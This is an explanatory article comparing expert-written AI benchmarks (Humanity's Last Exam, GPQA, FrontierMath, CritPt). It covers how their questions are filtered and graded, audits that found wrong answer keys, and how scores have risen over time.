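The calibration error is 73%. If the model had given 10% confidence for every answer, the error would have been zero, even with only 10 questions right. A low error therefore means only that confidence matches accuracy on average. A model can have a low error while answering few questions correctly and giving its right answers no more confidence than its wrong ones.

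Models can also rank differently on accuracy and calibration. On the exam's leaderboard, the most accurate entry (54.8%) has a calibration error of 39%, while the runner-up (46.5%) has an error of only 20%. If a model doesn't state a confidence level, the judge records 100%, which can inflate the calibration error when the answer is wrong.

### The first scores

The table shows the accuracy of five models on the original 3,000 questions and on the final 2,500, and their calibration error on the final set. DeepSeek-R1 could not process images, so its scores are for text-only questions.

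| Model | Accuracy on 3,000 questions | Accuracy on 2,500 questions | Calibration error on 2,500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 2.7% ± 0.6 | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | 4.1% ± 0.8 | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.0% | 4.6% ± 0.8 | 88% |
| o1 | 9.1% | 8.0% ± 1.1 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 9.4% | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 73% |

Every model scored slightly lower on the final set, but no drop was larger than the margin of error. The organisers had changed the judge in the meantime, so the drops are not evidence that the final questions were harder. Phan and colleagues also report that o3-mini, which OpenAI released about a week after the exam, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions.

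GPT-4o, o1, Claude and Gemini scored above zero even though the organisers had used these four models to filter the questions. This is partly because a multiple-choice question could enter the exam even if one model had answered it correctly, and partly because models don't always give the same answer twice. For example, if six models each have a 10% chance of answering an exact-match question correctly, all six will fail it about 53% of the time. The question then passes the filter, but each model still has a 10% chance of answering it correctly in the exam.

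Scores this low are a poor measure of the models' knowledge. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the final set. If each had exactly five options, a program that answered them at random and left all the other questions blank would score about 4.8%, which is more than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o had far more knowledge than such a program, but the filter had removed most of the questions it could answer. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The calibration errors are more informative, because they show that the models usually stated high confidence even though more than nine in ten of their answers were wrong.

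The leaderboard's ranking rule counts one model as better than another only if its score is higher and their margins of error don't overlap. By this rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tie, because Claude's range of 3.3% to 4.9% overlaps with Gemini's range of 3.8% to 5.4%.

The *Nature* paper also examines whether models do better when they write more. Reasoning models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, work through a problem at length before answering. Their accuracy rose with each doubling of the text they produced, up to about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then fell. The organisers conclude that a larger reasoning budget is not always better. But they grouped answers by length, and models may write most on the questions they find hardest, so the drop could reflect harder questions at least as much as any harm from extra reasoning.

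### Private questions and HLE-Rolling

The organisers kept a set of questions private from the start. After the release, they accepted late contributions and received thousands more submissions, which they reviewed by hand to form a second private set of similar difficulty. However, the leaderboard page gives scores only for the public questions, so readers can't use the private sets to check whether models have memorised the public ones.

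The organisers also maintain HLE-Rolling, a separate version of the exam in which they correct mistakes and add new questions. They do this so that researchers can switch to it when models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling", the point at which errors in the answer key hide any further improvement. In the version of 17 September 2026, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set.

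These replacements make scores from different versions hard to compare. Suppose a model answers 1,500 of 2,500 questions correctly, scoring 60%. The organisers then replace 200 of the questions it got right with 200 harder ones, and it gets 50 of those right. Its score falls to 54%, although the model has not changed. Any private question that becomes public in this way can also no longer be used to check for memorisation.

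The organisers' description of the exam has also changed. In the preprint, Phan and colleagues say they meant it as the "final closed-ended academic benchmark" to span a wide range of subjects. In January 2026, the *Nature* paper called it "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark" with the same breadth. The newer wording drops the prediction that nobody would need another exam like it, which fits the organisers' plans for a successor, HLE-Rolling. The *Nature* paper adds that the exam should hasten a move towards tests of more "dynamic and open-ended" abilities, which the exam's own rules exclude.

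## How do other expert-written tests differ in design?

Humanity's Last Exam used current models to decide which questions were hard enough and another model to mark the answers. Three other expert-written benchmarks use different methods for both. David Rein and colleagues made GPQA, which has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The research group Epoch AI made FrontierMath. CritPt (pronounced "critical point") dates from September 2025 and consists of physics problems modelled on small research projects.

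### Showing that a question is hard

A model filter shows that particular models failed a question. It can't show whether people find the question hard, or whether anyone can answer it at all. Rein and colleagues tested their questions on people instead, in four steps:

1. A specialist writes a question with four options and explains the right answer.
2. Another specialist in the same field answers it without seeing the key and comments on it, and the writer can then revise it.
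3. A third specialist answers the revised question.
4. Skilled people from other fields try it, with unrestricted access to the web.

These trials produced a human baseline, the accuracy of a defined group of people on the questions that models face. According to Steel.dev, a software company that keeps a registry of benchmarks, the experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified later. The non-experts answered 34% correctly, even with more than half an hour per question.

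Guessing among four options yields 25% on average, so the non-experts scored only about nine points above chance, even after searching online. The 31-point gap between the groups is good evidence that the questions require specialised knowledge that a clever outsider can't quickly find online. The experts' score is harder to interpret, because when they disagreed with the answer key, the question may have been too hard for them or the key may have been wrong.

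GPQA has 448 questions, 198 of which form a subset called Diamond. A question could enter Diamond only if both expert validators answered it correctly and most of the non-experts got it wrong. Unlike a filter based on models' answers, this rule excludes most questions that nobody can really answer and most that have a wrong answer key. If two experts and three non-experts all guessed among four options, a question would meet both conditions only about 5% of the time. A question with a wrong key would usually fail because both experts would have to make the same mistake as the writer.

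Published baselines for Diamond differ. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, from a company that tests AI models, gives 65% and 34%, but these describe the larger collection. The documentation for the *GPQA* test in Inspect Evals, a collection the UK government publishes, uses an expert baseline of 69.7%. An anonymous catalogue, labindex.pages.dev, lists 81.3%. If the 81.3% comes from the experts whose answers decided which questions to keep, it is too high, because the selection favoured questions they had got right. It would also mean that the selection rule had exceptions, since otherwise those experts would have scored 100%. The 69.7% baseline is probably safer to compare models with.

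For FrontierMath, Epoch AI relies on experts' judgement of difficulty. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson wrote in the benchmark's announcement, *FrontierMath* (2024), that specialists typically need hours or even days to solve a problem. Reviewers assess each problem's difficulty rating, but the announcement gives no measured human score. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said that the research-level problems he looked at were not really in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. A fair human baseline would therefore need a specialist in the right branch of mathematics for each problem. Even at four hours per problem, one attempt at all 338 current problems would take more than 1,300 hours.

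Epoch AI sorts FrontierMath problems into four tiers. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. "Undergraduate" presumably describes the background a solver needs rather than the time required, because its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours.

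CritPt has 71 problems, called challenges. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) report that the contributors compare these challenges to the warm-up exercises a professor might give a new graduate student. This comparison is also a judgement, not a measurement. The contributors divided each challenge into two to four smaller questions, called checkpoints, to make progress easier to see. There are 190 checkpoints in total.

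The one challenge that Zhu and colleagues published in full, with its solution, concerns a quantum computer that stores information in four quantum bits (qubits) in a way that reveals some errors. Each operation on a pair of qubits goes wrong with probability $p$, in one of 15 equally likely ways. The first checkpoint asks for the fidelity of the result, which here is the chance that no error has spoiled the intended state. The circuit has two such operations, and 12 of the 15 possible errors spoil the state, so the answer is:

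$$F = \left(1 - \frac{12}{15}p\right)^2$$

If operations fail 1% of the time, the fidelity is about 98.4%. The full challenge adds a fifth qubit to catch more errors, and the model must find the fidelity of the stored information after discarding every run in which an error is detected. The answer contains a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in $p$. A model could well solve the first checkpoint but fail the challenge.

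FrontierMath's tiers and CritPt's checkpoints provide the range of difficulty that Shevlane and colleagues wanted for early warning. Humanity's Last Exam has no difficulty levels. In CritPt's first trials, the best model without tools solved only 5.7% of the challenges, but models already showed some promise on the checkpoints.

### Making guesses fail

A program that picked options at random would get about 50 of the 198 Diamond questions right. Multiple-choice questions also help a model that knows something about the subject, since it can rule out implausible options or test each one against the conditions in the question.

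FrontierMath asks for large numbers or complicated mathematical objects instead of offering multiple-choice options. Besiroglu and colleagues put the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics at less than 1%. At that rate, random guessing would solve at most about three of the 338 problems. The hummingbird question in Humanity's Last Exam also requires a number, but the tendon count is presumably small. If it is between one and ten, a model that picked a whole number in that range at random would have a 10% chance of being right.

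Physics answers are easier to guess because very different systems often give the same simple result, such as 0, 1/2 or π. CritPt's contributors therefore ask for answers that depend on the details of the system, such as a number to several decimal places or a long formula. When they can't avoid a yes-or-no question, they ask several related ones and give credit only if every answer is right. The chance of guessing the answers to seven independent yes-or-no questions is below 1%.

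An answer that is hard to guess may still be easy to look up. FrontierMath and CritPt both use new, unpublished problems, though many of CritPt's stem from the contributors' published research. A contributor might change the conditions of a published result, apply a known method to a new system, or ask for an intermediate step that a paper left out. Zhu and colleagues tested whether models could still find the answers online. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 10.6% of the challenges when it could run code and 12.6% when it could also search the web. That is a difference of one to two problems out of 70, so searching helped very little, at least for that model. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) also uses unpublished physics problems with checkable answers.

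Neither precaution rules out shortcuts. A model might work out a few small cases by computer, notice a pattern and use it to find the large number, without being able to prove that the pattern holds. FrontierMath's reviewers look for such shortcuts, but Besiroglu and colleagues say only that these shortcuts "generally" don't work. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that a model can find answers to hard problems, but weaker evidence that it can prove those answers.

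Requiring answers that are hard to guess, such as 30-digit numbers, also limits the subjects a benchmark can cover, since few questions in history or law have answers like that. Humanity's Last Exam can include the humanities partly because its organisers accept answers that are easier to guess.

### Marking without a judge

GPQA is the easiest of the four to mark, because a program only has to compare one letter with another. Humanity's Last Exam needs a judge model. FrontierMath and CritPt require answers as computer code, to allow free-form answers without relying on a judge that might not understand the subject.

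On FrontierMath, a model can write and run Python programs while it works. It can use up to a million tokens, but once it reaches 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. The answer is a short Python function that takes no input and must finish within 30 seconds. A checking program runs the function and compares the result with the answer key. This allows answers that would be awkward to type, such as $2^{1000} - 1$, which has 302 digits but takes only one line of code to return.

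CritPt separates solving from formatting. The model first works through the problem in ordinary language and mathematics, then puts its final answer into a code template. The grading program accepts three kinds of answer:

- For numbers, the physicist who wrote the problem sets how far an answer may be from the key. Exact results must agree to 12 significant digits by default.
- For formulas, the program uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to check whether two expressions are equivalent. It can recognise that $(p+1)^2$ and $p^2 + 2p + 1$ are the same, for instance.
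- For results with too many equivalent forms, the model writes a Python function, and the program runs it on inputs that physicists have chosen. Agreement on those inputs doesn't prove that the function is right everywhere, but a wrong one is unlikely to pass them all.

If an answer has several parts, they must all be correct.

Code grades the same answer the same way every time, while a judge model may not, but code can only be used when a computer can check the answer. A CritPt problem can ask a model to interpret an experiment, for example, only if the interpretation can be expressed as a number or formula. Code also checks only the final answer, so a model gets full credit even if it makes two mistakes that cancel out. It can also reject a correct answer because of the form it is written in or because the answer key is wrong.

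### Keeping the answers secret

Anyone can obtain GPQA's questions and answers. One version has a password that keeps out the automated programs that collect web pages for training data, but people can still copy the questions. Rein and colleagues also ask people not to post questions online, yet the Inspect Evals documentation prints one in full. Artificial Analysis now reports a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that comes from having seen the questions.

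Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems and bases its reported scores on the private ones unless it says otherwise. Keeping problems private protects the test from most contamination, though OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of them. It also stops outside mathematicians from checking most of the answers. Every problem had been peer reviewed, and second reviews of a random sample had suggested that about 1 in 20 needed correction. But in June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Outside readers might have found some of these errors sooner. However, Humanity's Last Exam is public, and people found many disputed answers in it too, so secrecy is at most part of the reason for such errors.

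As a compromise, CritPt lets developers see the questions but not the answers. A developer runs its own model and sends the model's answers to a grading server, which returns the percentage of challenges solved. The server accepts only complete sets of 70 answers, and each account can submit ten sets a day. These limits make it hard to work out the answer key. Someone could change one answer at a time and watch the score, but they could check only about nine guesses a day, and the score would only confirm a correct answer they already had.

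### CritPt's second version

CritPt's makers released a revised version in 2026, which still has 70 test problems. Artificial Analysis ran the original without tools, according to its *CritPt Benchmark* page. In version 2, models can write and run code on a computer with no internet connection. The grading server used to be open to the public, but Artificial Analysis now limits it to approved labs and researchers, who must apply from an institutional email address.

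*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit in which physicists examined six physics benchmarks, including the original CritPt. Most of the answers they examined that had been marked wrong reflected faults in the benchmarks, such as ambiguous questions, incorrect solutions or marking errors. After the physicists repaired or excluded the flawed problems, 54 CritPt challenges remained, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of them at least once in four attempts. CritPt's contributors had spent more than 40 hours on the average challenge, with several rounds of review, but had still missed the faults.

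Artificial Analysis (2026) also made a harder subset of version 2. It tested seven leading models five times on each problem and dropped the 30 problems that all seven solved every time. GPT-6 Astra solves 72% of the remaining 40. If it solved the 30 easier problems every time, its score on the full set would be 84%. CritPt's makers had avoided choosing problems to suit a particular model's weaknesses, but this subset depends on which problems the seven models could solve.

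The best score on the original version is 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2. The difference between 35.7% and 72% does not measure progress, because the questions, the tools and the model are all different. Using code alone raised GPT-5's score on the original from 5.7% to 10.6%.

### Expert time and the number of questions

Careful checking limits how many questions a benchmark can have. CritPt's 71 challenges took 40 hours each, or more than 2,800 hours of expert work in total. At that rate, the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. The exam's organisers got that many questions by dividing the writing among many people and checking each question far less thoroughly.

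Having few questions also makes scores less precise. For a model that gets 70% of 40 questions right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 points for Humanity's Last Exam. Running the model five times on each question averages out random variation between attempts, but it can't show how the model would do on problems the experts didn't write.

The table compares the four benchmarks in their current versions. GPQA's human scores are for the larger collection, not for Diamond.

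| Benchmark | Size | Human baseline | Model filter | Answer format | Public or private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions | None reported | Yes | Short exact answers; about a quarter multiple-choice | Public, with separate private sets |
| GPQA | 448 questions, 198 in Diamond | Experts 65%, non-experts 34% | No | Four options | Public |
| FrontierMath | 338 problems | Estimated solving time only (hours to days) | None announced | Numbers or mathematical objects, returned by code | 12 problems public, the rest private |
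| CritPt | 70 test problems | Experts' judgement only (new graduate student) | Only in the 40-problem subset | Numbers, formulas or Python functions | Answers private; grading for approved users |

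## What happens when only questions that models fail are kept?

Humanity's Last Exam kept a question when the models' answers didn't match the key. A mismatch can mean that the question is hard, that the key is wrong, or that the wording is unclear. Because the filter keeps all three kinds of question, the finished exam has a higher share of mistakes than the submissions did. The filter also makes the models used for filtering look weaker and more overconfident than they are.

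### How wrong answers accumulate

Imagine that specialists submit 1,000 questions and that 50 of them, or 5%, have a wrong answer in the key. The models can solve 80% of the other 950, so the filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It keeps almost all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that finds the right answer disagrees with the key, and a model that gets the question wrong rarely makes the same mistake as the writer. The share of wrong keys among the survivors is therefore:

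$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.19} \approx 21\%$$

The writers got one answer in twenty wrong, and filtering raises that share to one in five of the questions kept. The share grows as the filter models get stronger. It would be about 10% if they could solve half of the sound questions, and 51% if they could solve 95%.

In the example, 24% of the questions pass the filter. For Humanity's Last Exam, just under 19% of logged attempts passed, though many of those attempts were repeated tries at the same question. Repeated tries can also add errors, because an edit could get a question past the models by introducing a mistake instead of making the question harder.

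Some sound questions also passed the filter for reasons unrelated to difficulty. According to the reviewer instructions reproduced by Phan and colleagues, models often answer correctly once someone tidies up the formulas or converts a picture into text. Reviewers were also asked to check that the model was actually wrong, because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected correct answers.

A recent study of MMLU, whose questions were not filtered against models, shows that disagreement from good models can be strong evidence that an answer key is wrong. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They found 63 wrong keys, which is 1.2% of the questions tested but 91% of the 69 disputed ones. A benchmark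 built from those 69 questions would consist almost entirely of questions with wrong keys. The models that filtered Humanity's Last Exam in 2024 were much weaker, so their disagreements with the key were more often their own mistakes.

### Low scores and overconfidence at launch

In the example with 1,000 questions, the models agree with the key on 760 before filtering, a score of 76%. They score zero on the 240 questions that remain. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the exam's low launch scores are "partially by design". They chose not to lower the scores further by rerunning the models and removing every question that one of them happened to get right.

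The filter also puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage against other models. A new model might also solve 760 of the 950 sound questions, but not quite the same ones. If it solves 50 of the 190 that the first models missed, it scores 21% on the filtered test. The jump from zero to 21% would look like rapid progress, although the new model is no better overall.

On the exam's text-only questions, o1, one of the models used as a filter, scored 7.8%, while o3-mini, which was not used, scored 13.4%. A real difference in mathematical skill probably explains much of that gap, because o3-mini's lead was largest in mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and o1 did better in the humanities (8.8% against 5.2%). The filter may also explain part of it. Two other models outside the filter, Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored only 3.0% and 6.6% on the full exam, so the questions were hard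 for models of that generation in general, not just for the six used to screen them.

The filter distorts calibration in a similar way. A model that states 80% confidence on 1,000 answers and gets 800 right is perfectly calibrated. If a benchmark keeps only the 200 questions the model missed, the model still states 80% confidence but gets none right, so its calibration error is 80%. If it gets a tenth of them right on a second try, the error is still 70%. The first models tested on Humanity's Last Exam had calibration errors of 73% to 89%.

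However, a good model should be less confident on questions it finds difficult. Suppose the model instead gives 95% confidence on 700 questions and 45% on the other 300, and is right at those rates. It still gets 800 right, but it doubted most of the 200 answers it got wrong, and its calibration error on those 200 is 57%. The real models had higher calibration errors than that, so they probably were overconfident on hard questions, as Phan and colleagues conclude. The exam can't show how overconfident they were on questions in general, because the filter had removed most of the ones they could answer.

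### The FutureHouse audit

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, published the first large outside audit of the exam in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using FutureHouse's own search agent, Crow, and independent specialists. Peer-reviewed papers supported about half of the official answers and directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 percentage points). For about a fifth of the questions, the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence.

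One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gave oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases do not count it. It also considered the question trivia rather than research. FutureHouse thought the incentive to write questions that models would fail had encouraged trick questions that confused even their writers and reviewers.

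A paper that contradicts the answer key doesn't prove the key wrong, because the paper may be mistaken and the exam's rules allowed questions based on unpublished research. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its search agent could find errors that reviewers had missed. But it published the questions that passed its checks as a separate set, which The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes as smaller and vetted.

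### The organisers' reply

Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper by reporting two audits they had done before release, each of 200 questions. Experts from leading American universities reviewed the answers, and the question writers could reply to objections. The first audit revealed some common types of imprecise question, such as those that depended on rounded numbers. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam, then used the second sample to estimate that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. The margin of error for a sample of 200 is about five percentage points either way.

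In response to FutureHouse, "Humanity's Last Exam" also reports a review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. The review found disagreement on about 18% of them, or 25% when counting every question to which a single reviewer objected. FutureHouse's estimate, with its margin of error, is about 25% to 33%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before a question counts as bad.

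The organisers give three reasons for requiring more than one dissenter. First, in several cases, one reviewer knew of a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. This is a good reason not to trust a lone objection. Second, some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and are hard for anyone else to verify. Such answers may be right, but the exam's rules called for answers that other experts would accept. Third, some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. That could excuse imperfect answers to those questions, but about three-quarters of the exam is not multiple-choice.

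The organisers add that doctors often disagree about complex health topics. This suggests that the dissenting experts may not have been careless, but also that some of these topics don't suit a test with one correct answer per question. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error, because a dissenting expert may be wrong and two experts may both approve a wrong answer.

Either the organisers' estimate or FutureHouse's could be right without the contributors having been unusually careless. If the filter models could solve 80% of sound questions, as in the earlier example, a 3.5% rate of wrong keys among submissions would rise to 15.4% in the exam, and a 7.6% rate would rise to 29%. These figures ignore human review, which presumably caught some mistakes.

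### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, a team from the Chinese technology company Alibaba published the most extensive check so far, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team judged 668 of the 2,500 questions sound, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its written solution. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts then decided how to classify it. They put a question in the sound group only if they had positive evidence that it was correct. In the second stage, two independent teams of specialists proposed repairs to each flawed question, and internal experts chose one or combined them. Alibaba's team repaired only questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought people could check the answers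 objectively.

The 1,832 questions not counted as sound were not necessarily wrong. Many of the 689 unsettled questions are in subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where the team often lacked the expertise or evidence to decide. Many of the repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score.

The table shows the results for seven models on the text-only questions. "Changed questions" are those where the team altered the question or its answer.

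| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
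| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Most models gained between 7 and 10 percentage points overall, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the changed questions, so if its performance on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the text-only exam. The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models. That is well above the organisers' figure of 15.4%, although some of the changes only fixed notation or formatting.

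The revisions also improved calibration. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45% to 36% on all questions, and from 63% to 28% on the changed ones. So part of what had looked like overconfidence came from marking the model wrong on faulty questions. Repairing badly worded questions also raised the models' average confidence on them by between 2 and 11 points, depending on the model.

Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the revision and had an interest in the results, because Alibaba develops the Qwen models. The scores show no obvious favouritism. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of 9, and still ranked behind the same models.

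The use of models in the repairs is a bigger concern. The team paid extra attention to questions that strong models kept failing, so it was more likely to notice a wrong key if the models had the right answer than if they gave the same wrong answer. Models could also suggest repairs. Zhai and colleagues say that these suggestions never replaced expert judgement, but their appendix includes instructions telling a model that it is "the final adjudicator" between candidate repairs. If the experts tended to accept the answers that models chose, similar models would score higher on the repaired questions. The gains are therefore likely to overstate how much the original keys had lowered the models' scores.

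One repair shows how hard it can be to tell. The question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small "draft" model suggests the next words and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects them. The target accepts a suggestion with a probability of

$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

where each $P$ is the probability that model gives to the suggested word. The question asked what the acceptance rate should be if the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The original key said that it would be less than 1, because graphics chips do the calculations in slightly different ways for the two roles. The team changed the key to exactly 1. That is right in theory, but the original answer describes what can happen on real hardware, so a specialist could defend either.

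Other corrections are more clear-cut. One medical question asked for the location of brain damage that had completely paralysed the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The original answer key gave the reticular formation, a network of cells running through the brainstem. The team changed the answer to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

### Errors without a filter: FrontierMath

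Epoch AI never announced that it kept only the FrontierMath problems that models failed, but its audit found an even larger share of errors. According to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the initial estimate was far lower, at 7% of problems.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and said it thought most of the flags were valid. After human review, it released a corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals, which together affected 42% of the original 350 problems. The update affected 19 of the 50 problems (38%) in Tier 4, the research-level tier, and 43% of those in the easier tiers.

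Very hard questions are prone to errors even without a filter. Their solutions are long, and one mistake is enough to spoil the answer. If each of a solution's 40 steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 33% chance that at least one is. A reviewer who reads the writer's solution may also accept a plausible false step that someone solving the problem from scratch would avoid, but few people have the knowledge and time to solve such problems themselves.

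FrontierMath's defences against guessing and memorisation also make mistakes in its answer key harder to spot. Reviewers have no published answer to compare with the key, and a wrong twelve-digit number looks as plausible as the right one.

The solution can also be correct while the question or the marking program is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three such faults, which the group fixed in January 2026. One public problem was misstated, and several models had correctly answered it as written. A Tier 4 problem was also misstated. On another Tier 4 problem, the marking program had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2.

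According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4 before the June corrections and about 72.5% after them. By Epoch AI's counts, Tier 4 shrank from 48 problems to 41, excluding the two public problems, so GPT-5.5 went from about 17 correct answers to about 30. That is a gain of 13, but Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. For the corrections to explain the gain, GPT-5.5 would have had to solve practically all of the corrected problems, although it had previously solved only about 60% of those that needed no correction.

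GPT-5.5 may have done so well on the corrected problems because the review used AI. A model is most likely to notice a wrong answer key when it can solve the problem itself, so the review would mainly have found errors in problems that models could solve, and may have missed errors in harder ones. If so, the new score overestimates GPT-5.5's ability on research-level problems, just as the old one underestimated it. Differences between the two test runs could also have contributed to the higher score.

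Epoch AI has since begun auditing benchmarks more widely, as Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions.

### The highest possible score

If 15% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 85%. Developers who don't know about the errors may think the model still has something to learn.

Something like this may have happened with FrontierMath. Before the audit, Epoch AI estimated from many repeated runs that models would solve at most 70% of the problems, even with unlimited further attempts. It believed then that only 7% of the problems were faulty, so most of the remaining 30% seemed too hard for the models. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, as the audit indicated, even a perfect model could have solved only about 67%, which is close to the estimated limit. The match may be a coincidence, since 70% was a deliberately generous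 upper bound.

As models improve, wrong answer keys also account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. On a benchmark with 15% wrong keys, a model that solves 80% of the sound questions is marked wrong on 32% of all questions, and nearly half of those are due to wrong keys. For a model that solves 95% of the sound questions, the share is 78%. Someone who studies such a model's failures to learn about its weaknesses would mostly be looking at errors in the benchmark.

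The changes in HLE-Verified suggest a ceiling of between 74% and 80% for the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. The ceiling would be 74% if a perfect model got none of the changed questions right under the original key. But the models in the table gave the original key's answer on 8% to 20% of those questions, which would raise the ceiling by two to five points. Some of these matches are legitimate, because HLE-Verified changed only the wording or notation of some questions. Where the original answer was wrong, a model that gives it has either made the same mistake as the question's writer or been exposed to the key. A score well above the ceiling would therefore be a sign of contamination.

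### Model rankings

Wrong keys reduce the gaps between models but need not change their order. Let $w$ be the share of questions with wrong keys, $a$ the share of sound questions a model solves, and $m$ how often it happens to agree with a wrong key. Its score is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - w)a + wm$$

If $m$ is the same for two models, the better one still scores higher, but its lead shrinks. If 15% of the answer keys are wrong, a true lead of 10 points becomes 8.5.

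The ranking of two models can change when their values of $m$ differ. Suppose model A solves 70% of the sound questions and model B solves 68%, but A agrees with 5% of the wrong keys and B agrees with 20%. A then scores 60.3% and B scores 60.8%, so the weaker model ranks higher. Errors concentrated in one subject can also change the ranking, because they hide the advantage of a model that is strong in that subject. In Zhai and colleagues' results, the biggest gains on changed questions were in physics and in biology and medicine. Comparisons between subjects are therefore less reliable than overall scores.

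So far, the overall rankings have changed little after revisions to the questions. The seven models in the HLE-Verified table kept the same order on the full set of questions, although two that had tied at 30.0% were 0.6 points apart afterward. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. For FrontierMath, Digital Applied reports that Epoch AI found similar rankings before and after the update.

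Rankings are less reliable when models have similar scores, because a single marking error can change their order. The faulty marking program that Epoch AI fixed in January had rejected one correct answer from GPT-5 Pro and one from each of several versions of GPT-5.2. On a set of 48 problems, one answer is worth about two percentage points. The usual margin of error doesn't cover such mistakes, because it reflects only chance in the choice of questions.

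## How long do these tests stay ahead of the models?

Errors in an answer key can move a score by several percentage points, but newer models have raised the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam by nearly 50 points since January 2025. These scores fall into two sets that are easy to confuse. In one, the model has only what it learned in training. In the other, it also has tools, usually web search and a way to run code.

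### Scores since January 2025

| Date | Model (developer) | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 25.3% | – |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy (xAI) | – | 50.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 38.3% | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | – | 53.0% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 56.8% | 64.7% |
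| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 55.5% | – |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 (DeepSeek) | 42.7% | 60.0% |

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) lists the two scores for August 2025. Anthropic (2026) published the figure for Opus 4.6, and both scores for Claude Mythos Preview are in that model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. The Fable 5 score is from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists the scores DeepSeek reported for its own models.

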